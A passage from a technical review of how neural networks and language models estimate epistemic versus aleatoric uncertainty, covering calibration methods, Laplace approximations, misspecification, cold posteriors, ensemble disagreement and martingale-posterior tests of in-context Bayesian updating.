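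These methods also require more memory or computation than early reports suggested. Yang and colleagues measured only 1–5% extra memory, but that was for fine-tuning and fitting the posterior. Samplawski and colleagues measured memory during prediction and found that Laplace-LoRA's use grew steeply with model size. The sampling methods used no extra memory, but they ran the whole model ten times per question.

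### Adjusting the two parts separately

Temperature scaling raises or lowers all uncertainty together. *JUCAL* instead uses two constants, which it fits to held-out data after an ensemble has finished training. If $f_m(x)$ are the scores of member $m$ and $\bar f(x)$ is their average, the new prediction is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar f(x) + c_2\,\big(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\big)}{c_1}\right).$$

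The constant $c_1$ is an ordinary temperature, and $c_2$ scales the disagreement between members. Suppose two members give log-odds of 4 and 0 for "yes", or probabilities of 98% and 50%. Doubling $c_2$ moves the log-odds to 6 and −2, and the average probability falls from 74% to 56%. If both members had given log-odds of 2, doubling $c_2$ would have changed nothing. Adjusting $c_2$ can therefore lower confidence only where the members disagree.

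On twelve text-classification datasets, *JUCAL* improved the log-loss of fine-tuned ensembles by up to 15% compared with other calibration methods. Five-member ensembles calibrated with JUCAL often did better than fifty-member ensembles calibrated with temperature scaling. The paper also checks the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty directly, by comparing ensembles trained on 10% of the data with ensembles trained on all of it. With fifty members, the epistemic part was smaller with more data on all six tasks, while the aleatoric part did not systematically decrease.

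That is the right direction, but the amounts may still be wrong. *JUCAL* chooses both constants by log-loss on single labels. For two members that predict 0.9 and 0.1, doubling $c_2$ raises the epistemic share but leaves the average at 0.5, just as halving an epinet's temperature does. So no single label for that input could show whether the change was an improvement.

### Joint predictions with linearised Laplace

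Joint log-loss is a better test of whether a posterior captures ignorance. Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace*, measured it on photographs, using dyadic batches, each with ten labels for two images. They drew samples from the linearised posterior by fitting the linearised network to random noise, much as a linear epinet trains on noisy labels. The samples keep the correlations between inputs that the probit formula discards.

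| Photographs | Method | Log-loss, one label | Log-loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Single network | 1.40 | 13.97 |
| | Ensemble of five | 0.90 | 6.86 |
| | Laplace, Kronecker factors | 1.12 | 4.92 |
| | Laplace, sampled | 1.07 | 5.14 |
| ImageNet | Single network | 0.94 | 9.35 |
| | Ensemble of five | 0.82 | 6.70 |
| | Laplace, Kronecker factors, fitted prior | 1.49 | 6.29 |
| | Laplace, sampled, fitted prior | 0.92 | 7.81 |
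| | Laplace, sampled, prior variance ten times larger | 0.92 | 5.61 |

Ensembles performed best on single labels, and the Laplace approximation performed best on ten. On ImageNet, the Kronecker version of Laplace beat the ensemble on ten labels but did worse than a single network on one label. The sampled version beat the ensemble on ten labels only after the researchers increased the prior variance by hand. They had reason to think the fitted value had not converged, but the prior scale clearly determines much of the result, as it does for epinets.

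The batches also reuse each photograph's one label, so a model scores better if it represents randomness as ignorance. Antorán and colleagues note that the Kronecker version overestimates uncertainty, yet it had the best ten-label score on CIFAR-100.

Linearised Laplace did worse than a plain network on the Neural Testbed, where the true probabilities are known. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues, 2023) reports KL divergence, scaled so that a uniform guess scores 1 and lower is better. A plain network scored 0.391 and an ensemble 0.381, while two versions of linearised Laplace scored 0.567 and 0.643. All four were about 92% accurate.

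Kristiadi and colleagues call the results preliminary and could not explain them. They used the probit formula, which may have removed any advantage on joint predictions. But the formula can't easily explain why Laplace did worse than a plain network, and other ways of making predictions gave similar scores. More likely, the posterior was too wide, which worsens scores when labels are random but not when they are reused. Whatever the cause, the good scores on photographs are not enough to show that linearised Laplace separates ignorance from randomness.

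### What the base model never learned

All the adapter methods treat the pretrained weights as certain. Their posterior describes which corrections fit the fine-tuning data, so it covers uncertainty about the new task but not how well the pretraining text supported the base model's original predictions.

Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of ten possible birth dates for someone, and is then fine-tuned to answer briefly on data that never mentions this person. Every plausible adapter may leave the ten probabilities unchanged. If so, the mutual information is zero, and all 2.30 nats of entropy count as aleatoric, even though the person has only one birth date.

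In practice, random changes to an adapter also disturb answers on topics outside the fine-tuning data, so some disagreement may appear. But the amount of disagreement depends on the fine-tuning data and the prior variance, not on how often the pretraining text mentioned the date.

Yang and colleagues defend leaving out pretraining on the grounds that its datasets are huge and pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated. This is a good reason to expect sensible total uncertainty, but it doesn't justify ignoring the ignorance left over from pretraining, because a model can be calibrated and still lack knowledge. For example, a model that gives ten dates 10% each and is right one time in ten is perfectly calibrated.

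Fine-tuning often can't fill such gaps. Samplawski and colleagues found that on MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, it raised accuracy only from 50.2% to 51.3% and increased log-loss from 1.75 to 4.76. They suggest that the base model lacked the necessary knowledge and that the training data was too weak to supply it.

In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) computed mutual information from adapters for Mistral-7B. They classify uncertainty about anything the model's architecture can't learn, such as the square root of 123,456,789, as aleatoric. This is consistent if the model is permanently fixed, but a calculator would remove the uncertainty. A system that sought help only for uncertainty labelled epistemic would not use the calculator.

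*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* proposes to count uncertainty as epistemic if any available experiment would reduce it. An experiment can be a question to the user or a document that the system looks up. If $C$ is the extra information, the reducible part of the uncertainty about an answer $Y$ to a question $x$ is

$$H[P(Y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{c}\,H[P(Y \mid x, c)].$$

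In the Harry Potter example, if the user is equally likely to mean either of two countries with different release dates, every adapter may give the same 50/50 prediction. The mutual information from the adapters is then zero, but asking which country the user means removes all 0.693 nats of uncertainty. For the birth date, asking the user probably wouldn't help, but a reliable biography would remove all 2.30 nats. A chatbot can't retrain itself during a conversation, so estimates of these reductions are more useful to it than estimates of uncertainty about its weights.

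The paper classes Laplace-LoRA as a method for estimating total uncertainty. This matches how Yang and colleagues tested it, although the same posterior could also provide mutual information. The broader definition has its own difficulty, because the system has to predict what the user or document might say before it asks. The paper suggests the language model could simulate the possible replies. For a missing birth date, the simulated replies would come from the same ten guesses, and the estimate would be right only if the model expected the biography to give the date.

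## Why can measured epistemic uncertainty vanish while the network is still wrong?

Ensembles and approximate posteriors both measure epistemic uncertainty by how much their hypotheses disagree. Disagreement reflects how well the data separates the hypotheses, but not whether any of them is true. If none is true, a condition statisticians call *misspecification*, more data can remove the disagreement without removing the error.

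### Converging on the nearest hypothesis

Suppose answers really occur with probabilities $p$, and two hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$ both give other probabilities. Each new answer $y$ changes the logarithm of the odds between them by $\log h_1(y)/h_2(y)$. On average this equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,h_2)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,h_1)$, so after $n$ answers the odds in favour of $h_1$ have grown by a factor of about

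$$\exp\big(n\,[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,h_2)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,h_1)]\big).$$

Only the difference between the two distances matters. The hypothesis nearest to the truth in KL divergence wins, even if it is far away.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near this hypothesis if the prior gives its neighbourhood enough weight and the set of hypotheses isn't too complex. In their rough interpretation of the theorem, this happens at the best rate the model allows, so a narrow posterior doesn't indicate that the model is right. This concentration can be harmless, since a learner that wrongly assumes Gaussian noise can still recover the right regression curve.

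A misspecified posterior can also fail to concentrate on the nearest hypothesis. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that the theorem needs stronger assumptions than its counterpart for correct models. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes simulations in which half the data points were noisy and the other half lay exactly at zero, while the model assumed equal noise everywhere. The nearest hypothesis was a flat line, but the posterior moved to more and more complicated curves as the data grew. So a misspecified posterior can be too narrow or spread over the wrong hypotheses, and its width doesn't measure the error in either case.

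### A human who is never random

Suppose a human chooses between two paths in many different situations. In half of them the human always goes left, and in the other half always right. The model can't tell which is which, so each of its hypotheses is a single probability $\theta$ of going left, the same in every situation. The average distance from the truth to a hypothesis is

$$-\tfrac12\log\theta-\tfrac12\log(1-\theta).$$

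This is smallest at $\theta=0.5$, where it is 0.693 nats, compared with 1.204 nats at $\theta=0.9$. After only ten choices, five each way, the odds have shifted by a factor of 165 in favour of 0.5 over 0.9.

If all values of $\theta$ start out equally plausible and the human has gone left exactly half the time, the posterior's standard deviation after $n$ choices is $1/(2\sqrt{n+3})$. The table below also shows what a querying imitator would do with 1,001 hypotheses (0, 0.001, 0.002, ..., 1) and the threshold $\alpha=10^{-14}$ from the travel agency.

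| Choices seen | Standard deviation | Mutual information | Distance to the truth | Imitator asks | Imitator takes the wrong path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.040 | 0.693 | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.693 | 65% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.0005 | 0.693 | 23% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.693 | 8% | 46% |

After 10,000 choices, the prediction is off by 0.5 in every situation, a hundred times the posterior's standard deviation. The imitator was much safer after ten choices, when it asked nearly every time. Asking doesn't help it recover, because the human's replies are also split evenly and make it even more confident in 0.5.

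Under the guarantee of Cohen and colleagues, the imitator would take any action at most 1.08 times as often as the human. The human never takes the wrong path, so the limit for that path is zero, but the imitator exceeds it in 46% of situations. The proof doesn't apply because the true human is not among the hypotheses. The imitator's overall record wouldn't look suspicious either, since it goes left half the time, as the human does.

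The model may be unable to tell the situations apart for two reasons. The input may contain the cue that the human uses, such as a road sign, but the hypotheses don't use it. Or the cue may be missing from the input. Then 50/50 is the right prediction given that input, and many researchers would call the uncertainty aleatoric. The imitator makes the same mistakes in both cases, but the possible remedies differ.

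### Error that gets counted as noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that finite data and regularisation (penalties that keep a network simple) systematically push trained networks away from the truth, even though networks can represent almost any function and their hypotheses should therefore include something close to it. If every member of an ensemble makes the same error, they don't disagree about it, so measuring epistemic uncertainty by their disagreement misses the error.

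The error then appears in the aleatoric estimate. A network that learns the noise level from its prediction errors estimates it as roughly the true noise variance plus the squared error of its average prediction. In the example of the two paths, with left coded as 1 and right as 0, the true variance is zero in each situation and the squared error is $0.5^2=0.25$. The model therefore estimates a variance of 0.25 and classifies nearly all of it as randomness in the human.

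Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with an ensemble trained on a curve that was hard to learn on the left, where there was almost no noise, and easy on the right, where there was a lot. The networks failed to fit the left side. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty there was low when it should have been high, and its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was far too high.

Johnson and colleagues found the same problem with a probability that varied quickly in one region and slowly elsewhere. Given many samples, both an ensemble and a Gaussian process became confident in a wrong answer in the region they fitted badly. These are small artificial problems, chosen to make the failure easy to see. They show that flexible models can fail this way, but not how common the failure is in large ones.

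### Cold posteriors

Researchers who sample from a network's posterior often make it narrower on purpose. A *cold posterior* raises the posterior to the power $1/T$, with a temperature $T$ below 1:

$$p_T(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\propto\big[p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}.$$

This temperature acts on the probabilities of hypotheses, unlike the softmax temperature, which acts on the probabilities of answers. For a Gaussian posterior with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$,

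$$\left[e^{-(\theta-\mu)^2/2s^2}\right]^{1/T}=e^{-(\theta-\mu)^2/2Ts^2},$$

so the mean stays the same and the variance becomes $Ts^2$. Setting $T=0.1$ amounts to counting every observation ten times, and sharpening the prior to match. In the example of the two paths, it would reduce the standard deviation from 0.005 to 0.0016 and leave the prediction at 0.5.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, showed that cooling the posterior can improve predictions substantially. They drew 27 networks from the posterior of an image classifier for CIFAR-10 and averaged their predictions. At $T=1$, the average did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Accuracy and log-loss improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1, and the average still beat the single network at 0.0001. For a classifier of film reviews, the best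 temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They also found that earlier papers had used cold posteriors without emphasizing it, one of them because of a programming mistake.

By the Gaussian formula, a temperature of 0.0001 makes the standard deviation a hundred times smaller. The posterior of a real network isn't Gaussian, so that number is only a guide, but the temperature that gives the best single-label predictions may leave very little disagreement for measuring epistemic uncertainty. *Priors Matter* (2025) describes cooling as deliberately underestimating uncertainty, but it found that colder posteriors did better in reinforcement learning on small video games, where an agent's performance depends partly on its uncertainty estimates.

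### Why does cooling help?

If the prior and likelihood were right and the sampling exact, $T=1$ would give the best predictions on average. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this with small networks on data generated from the model's own prior. With real data, at least one of these conditions must fail, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

**Curated labels.** The makers of image datasets often drop pictures whose labels are doubtful. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) argues that each remaining label therefore counts as more than one observation. For example, if three annotators had to agree before a picture was kept, the probability of the label is $p^3$ rather than $p$, which has the same effect on the likelihood as $T=1/3$. In the paper's experiments, adding noise to the labels removed the advantage of cooling and eventually reversed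 it.

**Data augmentation.** Training often uses shifted and mirrored copies of each picture, and it isn't clear how many observations these copies should count as. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) sampled posteriors far more carefully, using as much computation on CIFAR-10 as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. Without augmentation, the posteriors sampled at $T=1$ performed better than both single networks and ensembles, and the paper calls the cold posterior effect largely an artefact of augmentation. But these posteriors performed worse than ordinary networks on damaged images, and cooling helped on those images.

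**Poor priors.** Wenzel and colleagues drew random networks from their Gaussian prior and found that a typical one put nearly all images in the same few classes. Changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020) points to a different fault in common priors, which imply much more randomness in the labels than image datasets contain. Cooling the posterior usually reduces this excess aleatoric uncertainty. On this account, a cold posterior predicts better partly because it corrects aleatoric uncertainty, even though its most direct effect is to shrink epistemic uncertainty.

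**Poor inference.** Many methods approximate the posterior by treating each weight as independent. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, proved for linear regression that this approximation gives too much variance, on average, on inputs like the training data. Suppose there are ten training inputs, all equal to (1, 1), with a noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of 1 for each of two coefficients:

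| New input | Exact variance | Independent weights | Temperature that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), like the training data | 0.095 | 0.182 | 0.52 |
| (1, −1), unlike the training data | 2 | 0.182 | 11 |

Cooling the posterior fixes the result on the familiar input but worsens it on the unfamiliar one. In Odgers and colleagues' experiments, too, cold posteriors did better on familiar data and warm ones ($T$ above 1) on unfamiliar data. A temperature tuned on ordinary test data would therefore be wrong for deciding when to ask for help in a new situation.

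None of these explanations covers every case. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) produced the effect separately with curation, data augmentation and the prior, found no effect in a real curated dataset, and concluded that a single simple fix is unlikely. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) adds that misspecification makes cooling helpful only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it fits the data less closely than it should.

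*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), a review that appeared in *Statistical Science* in 2026, says that the cold posterior effect still lacks a complete explanation, and *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats it as a reason to question both priors and inference. The most reasonable reading is that $T=1$ isn't inherently bad for neural networks and that a cold optimum has several possible causes. Such an optimum doesn't show that the network's epistemic uncertainty is lower than the ordinary posterior implies.

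### Large networks that agree with each other

Ensemble members can also disagree less when the networks are bigger. In theory they should disagree more, because a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10, varying the number of units and the amount of data. For digits, mutual information, which measures the disagreement, fell as the networks grew. For CIFAR-10, it dropped in large networks with little training data, where they expected it to peak. Some of these ensembles were less uncertain about house numbers, which they had never seen, than about the kinds of picture in their training data. Using mutual information to detect the unfamiliar images was then worse than guessing.

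Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation that starts with ordinary averaging. Suppose that a large collection of small models is split evenly between predictions of 0.9 and 0.1. Their variance is 0.16 and their mutual information 0.368 nats. Now put the models into random groups of 100 and treat each group's average as one prediction. The variance of the averages is $0.16/100=0.0016$, so most of them lie within 0.04 of 0.5, and their mutual information is only about 0.003 nats. Mutual information obeys a chain rule:

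$$\text{disagreement among all models}=\text{disagreement between groups}+\text{disagreement within groups}.$$

The other 0.365 nats are still there, within the groups. But someone who sees only the averages would count them as aleatoric.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network acts like an average of many models, because its layers add up the contributions of many units that could have served as separate models. Each member of an ensemble of wide networks would then already be an average, so the members would agree even where the units within them disagree.

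The averaging argument is proven for explicit groups of networks, and Kirsch tested it by grouping 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into larger and larger sub-ensembles. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them collapsed on pictures of house numbers, and detection of these unfamiliar pictures slowly got worse. The networks themselves had not changed, so anyone who kept their individual predictions could reverse both effects.

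The evidence for single wide networks is less direct. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. In the table below, the middle column gives the average mutual information on clothing minus the average on digits, and the right-hand column gives the probability that a picture of clothing gets a higher score than a digit.

| Width of the networks | Difference in mutual information | Detection of clothing |
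|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.188 | 0.824 |
| 4× | 0.169 | 0.840 |
| 8× | 0.144 | 0.842 |
| 32× | 0.099 | 0.847 |
| 128× | 0.100 | 0.848 |

The difference nearly halved, but detection improved slightly. A system that flags its most uncertain 5% of inputs would perform no worse here. A system that flags inputs above a fixed level of mutual information would flag fewer as its networks got wider, and the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty would also change.

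Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement from one wide digit network by searching for ten different subsets of its weights that each classified digits well. The ten sub-networks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks. That fits the hypothesis, but the search rewarded differences between the subsets, so it may have created some of the disagreement it found. The sub-networks' total uncertainty was worse than the original network's at detecting clothing. Kirsch also split the predictions of large pretrained image classifiers into predictions for separate parts of the picture, and describes the results as mixed but promising.

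The collapse occurs in explicit ensembles of ensembles and several small image classifiers, but its cause in wide networks remains a hypothesis, as Kirsch says. These experiments didn't include language models. The larger networks were also often more accurate, so part of the drop in uncertainty on familiar images may reflect real learning, but that doesn't justify low uncertainty on images that belong to none of the classes.

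### Would the proposed remedies help the imitator?

Warming the posterior widens it, the opposite of what cooling does, but this makes the imitator safer only by giving less weight to the data it has seen. In the example of the two paths, we could give each of the 10,000 choices one ten-thousandth of its normal weight, so that together they count as a single choice. The standard deviation would rise to 0.25, and the imitator would ask nearly every time. It would do the same with a human who really did choose at random, because the two humans produce the same kind of data.

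Choosing the temperature from data doesn't help either. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) picks it by maximising a likelihood, to avoid trying many values. But with 5,000 choices each way, the log-loss from predicting each choice from all the others varies by at most about 0.0001 nats across temperatures. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves something similar for a broad range of models. Once there is a moderate amount of data, changing the weight of the likelihood hardly affects predictions, whether or not the model is correct, and it can't repair the poor calibration that misspecification causes. The proof's assumptions hold for a model with one probability, but not for Bayesian neural networks.

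Grünwald and van Ommen designed SafeBayes, a method for misspecified models that learns how much weight to give the data. It was very effective on their regression problem. However, it reduces the weight substantially only when the posterior fails to concentrate, and here the posterior concentrates on 0.5.

*Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) simulates a regression that leaves out a relevant variable, much as the imitator's model leaves out the cue. One form of cross-validation gave the data a weight that shrank roughly as $1/n$, which would stop the posterior from narrowing. Two other methods settled on a constant weight. The shrinking weight probably helped because the regression model assumed a fixed level of noise that was too low, so a wide posterior made up for the missing variation. The imitator's model already predicts 50/50,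 and a wider posterior around 0.5 would not improve that prediction.

A wider class of models works well if the input contains the cue. A model with separate probabilities for the two kinds of situation would learn from about 5,000 examples of each and assign the right path a probability of about 0.9998. A neural network needs both enough capacity to use the cue and training that finds it. Making the network wider may also reduce the disagreement between ensemble members, so their agreement would be poor evidence that they have found the cue.

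If the cue is missing, a wider hypothesis class can at least represent the problem. One hypothesis could be that the human chooses at random everywhere, and another that the human has a fixed but unknown choice in each situation. With only one choice observed per situation, the data can't distinguish the two, just as single labels couldn't show whether the X-rays were ambiguous or clear. If the hypotheses start out equally plausible, 0.347 of the 0.693 nats of uncertainty stay epistemic until a situation repeats. An imitator that kept both "always left here" and "always right here" would ask the human every time. This is safe, and the data doesn't justify asking less often, but it would never save the human any work.

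Ordinary checks on held-out data don't detect the error. The human goes left in half of the new situations, so the prediction is calibrated, and its log-loss of 0.693 nats equals the expected loss under the model's own predicted probabilities.

A check can succeed if the tester has information that the model didn't use. Suppose the tester sorts the held-out situations by road sign and finds that the human went left in all 20 situations with a certain sign. A human who chose at random would do that about one time in a million. If nobody recorded the signs, the tester can put the human in the same situation twice, which is the idea behind training on pairs. If the second choice matches the first in all ten situations tested, the evidence favours a consistent human over a random one by 1,024 to 1. This would show that the imitator's uncertainty is epistemic, but the imitator would still need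 the human's answer in each new situation until someone added the missing cue to its input.

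## Does a language model update like a Bayesian learner on data it generates itself?

Testing whether a person chooses consistently requires a second choice from that person. A language model can simulate that choice and many more, each time with the earlier choices in its prompt. Long before language models existed, statisticians worked out when the variation among such simulated sequences measures a learner's epistemic uncertainty. The method needs no ensemble or extra human answers, but the model's predictions must be coherent with one another, as a Bayesian learner's would be.

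### Data whose order doesn't matter

A sequence of observations is *exchangeable* if putting it in a different order doesn't change its probability. Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable, because "heads, heads, tails" is exactly as likely as "tails, heads, heads". The words of a sentence are not. In symbols, every reordering $\sigma$ of every stretch of $n$ observations must satisfy

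$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n)=P(y_{\sigma(1)},\dots,y_{\sigma(n)}).$$

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a learner whose predictions are exchangeable, however long the sequence, predicts as if it had a prior $\pi$ over hidden answer distributions $\theta$:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\int \prod_{i=1}^n p_\theta(y_i)\,\pi(d\theta).$$

The learner doesn't have to store $\theta$ or $\pi$. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) points out that this applies to any network trained to predict the next item in a sequence. If its predictions are exchangeable, it has an implicit prior, and conditioning on observed data gives it an implicit posterior.

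A weaker condition is often enough. Let $p_n(y)$ be the probability that the learner gives to $y$ as the next observation after seeing $n$ of them. The *martingale property* requires this prediction to stay the same on average when the learner first generates an observation of its own and conditions on it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_{n+1}(y)\mid y_1,\dots,y_n\big]=p_n(y).$$

A simulated toss comes from what the learner already believes, so it contains no new information about the coin and shouldn't change the learner's prediction on average. The retrained network violated this rule when its probability of "rabbit" moved from 0.5 to an average of 0.6. Every exchangeable learner satisfies the rule, but so do some learners that aren't exchangeable.

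Joseph Doob proved that a bounded quantity with this property always converges, so if a learner keeps generating tosses and conditioning on them, its prediction approaches a limit. The limit may differ from run to run, and the average over all runs is the learner's present prediction. The limits therefore correspond to the hypotheses in a posterior, and their spread is the learner's epistemic uncertainty.

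### Simulating the missing data

Suppose a coin has come up heads three times in four tosses, and the learner started with a uniform prior over its bias. The probability of heads on the next toss is $(1+3)/(2+4)=2/3$. A simulated head would raise it to 5/7, and a simulated tail would lower it to 4/7. The average is

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac57+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac47=\tfrac{14}{21}=\tfrac23,$$

so the martingale property holds.

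Suppose the learner now generates several thousand tosses, updating after each one, until the frequency of heads settles. It may settle near 0.8 in one run and near 0.5 in the next. Over many runs, these frequencies follow a Beta(4, 2) distribution, the exact posterior for this coin, with mean 2/3 and standard deviation 0.18. After 267 heads in 400 tosses, the learner would also predict 2/3, but the frequencies would have a standard deviation of only 0.023.

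This procedure is called *predictive resampling*. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) turned it into a general method in *Martingale posterior distributions* and named the distribution of the limits the *martingale posterior*. They argue that uncertainty about a quantity comes from missing observations, since anyone who had seen the whole population would know its value. In one example, they started with ten measurements of an unknown average and simulated a thousand more, many times over. The resulting distribution was very close to the exact posterior.

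Their method also works with predictors that have no explicit prior, and statisticians have since extended it to time series and other kinds of data, according to *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026). But a predictor without an explicit prior still makes assumptions. The simplest such predictor draws each new coin toss at random from the tosses so far. After four heads in four tosses, it would generate only heads and report no epistemic uncertainty, whereas a uniform prior would give a standard deviation of 0.14 for the probability of heads.

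Finding the posterior variance requires simulating only two tosses ahead, because the variance equals the covariance of those tosses, as it did for jointly predicted pairs of human answers. In the example with three heads in four tosses, the probability of two simulated heads is $2/3\cdot5/7=0.476$. Subtracting $(2/3)^2=0.444$ gives a variance of 0.032, or a standard deviation of 0.18.

### Coherent predictions can still be wrong

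The martingale property rules out drift, but it doesn't determine how strongly a learner should react to tosses it generates itself. The three predictors below have each seen three heads in four tosses, and all satisfy the property.

| Predictor | Heads after a simulated head | Heads after a simulated tail | Average | Standard deviation of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with a uniform prior | 0.714 | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.18 |
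| Ignores its own tosses | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Repeats its first simulated toss forever | 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.47 |

The predictor in the middle row treats all its uncertainty as aleatoric. The one in the bottom row treats all of it as epistemic, even though the coin has already landed on both sides. Both would pass a test for drift, so a model that passes may still have the wrong amount of epistemic uncertainty. A model that fails can't be a Bayesian learner for exchangeable data.

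### Coins, measurements and patients

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran the test on Llama 2 and Mistral (7 billion weights each), GPT-3 in two sizes, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *In-context learning* is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, and several earlier papers had argued that it amounts to Bayesian inference.

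Each prompt stated that the data were independent draws from one distribution and listed between 20 and 100 of them for the model to continue. In the main experiments, the researchers generated 200 continuations per setting. Short continuations were half as long as the observed data, and long ones were twice as long. The model must not be able to tell real data from simulated data, or it could reasonably treat them differently. GPT-4's interface marked the model's own output, so the researchers pasted each simulated value into the user's part of the prompt before asking for the next.

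They computed three statistics and compared them with those of a Bayesian learner in the same situation:

- the average of the first half of a continuation minus the average of the second half, which should be close to zero
- whether a simulated value is as closely related to the next value as to one several steps later, which it should be
- how much the estimated frequency varies between continuations, which should shrink as the model sees more real data

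| Experiment | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | Heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | Most models passed on short continuations, though GPT-4 failed at 0.3 and 0.5. Failures were more frequent on long ones |
| Measurements | Normal distribution with variance 1 and an average of −1, 0 or 1 | With an average of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on short continuations. With an average of 0, many passed |
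| Patients | A disease affecting 30% of people without fever and 70% of those with it | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short continuations |

When the researchers made the continuations of coin tosses ten times as long as the data, the open models' predictions drifted steadily towards one side of the coin, becoming more confident on the basis of tosses the models had generated themselves. Falck and colleagues expected a problem like this because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, it does so in 22% of continuations with 25 steps and 63% of those with 100.

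A model can pass the drift test without updating like a Bayesian learner, as GPT-3.5 did. In the measurement experiment with an average of −1, its simulated values had a variance of 0.711, with a 95% interval from 0.680 to 0.742. The prompt stated that the noise had a variance of 1, so a Bayesian learner's predictive variance would be 1 plus its epistemic variance. GPT-3.5's epistemic variance would have to be about −0.29, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative.

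The researchers limited their check of how the spread shrinks to a fair coin and short continuations, where the models had roughly passed the other tests. A Bayesian learner's spread halves when the data quadruple. The spread of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also too confident when it had seen few tosses. An unusual prior can't easily explain both results, because a strong prior near 0.5 would account for the early confidence but would also keep the spread small later. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian learner but didn't match it.

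Even their better result is weak evidence of a useful posterior, because most of the variation between short continuations comes from chance in the simulated tosses. After 25 heads in 50 tosses, the frequency of heads in 25 tosses simulated by a Bayesian learner has a standard deviation of 0.12. For a predictor that ignores its own tosses, the standard deviation is 0.10, and both shrink at the same rate with more data. The test would have to detect a difference of about a sixth to distinguish a model with the right epistemic uncertainty from one with none.

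GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst, and they were the only two models with *instruction tuning*, the further training that makes a model follow requests. This is consistent with the damage that instruction tuning does to calibration, but two models are too few to establish the cause. Falck and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on data like the test data, including 10,000 sequences of coin tosses. The fine-tuned model came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some of the checks.

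This is convincing evidence that language models from 2020 to 2023 were not exact Bayesian learners, even on tasks simple enough to work out by hand. Those models are several generations old, and the simple tasks and long continuations used to test them are far from ordinary use.

### Newer models and a partial defence

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reach a more favourable conclusion about Bayesian updating. They gave open models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 the results of real coin tosses and compared the next prediction with a Bayesian learner's. All the models were initially biased towards heads. Those without instruction tuning mostly gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. With more tosses in the prompt, the models' predictions changed roughly as a Bayesian learner's would, so Gupta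 and colleagues attribute most of the error to poor priors rather than to the updating.

The fit improved when the Bayesian learner discounted old tosses. After each new toss, the learner multiplies its earlier counts of heads and tails by a factor $\gamma$ below 1, then adds one to the count for the side that came up. This makes sense if the coin's bias may change, and in one experiment the probability of heads switched from 75% to 25% halfway through.

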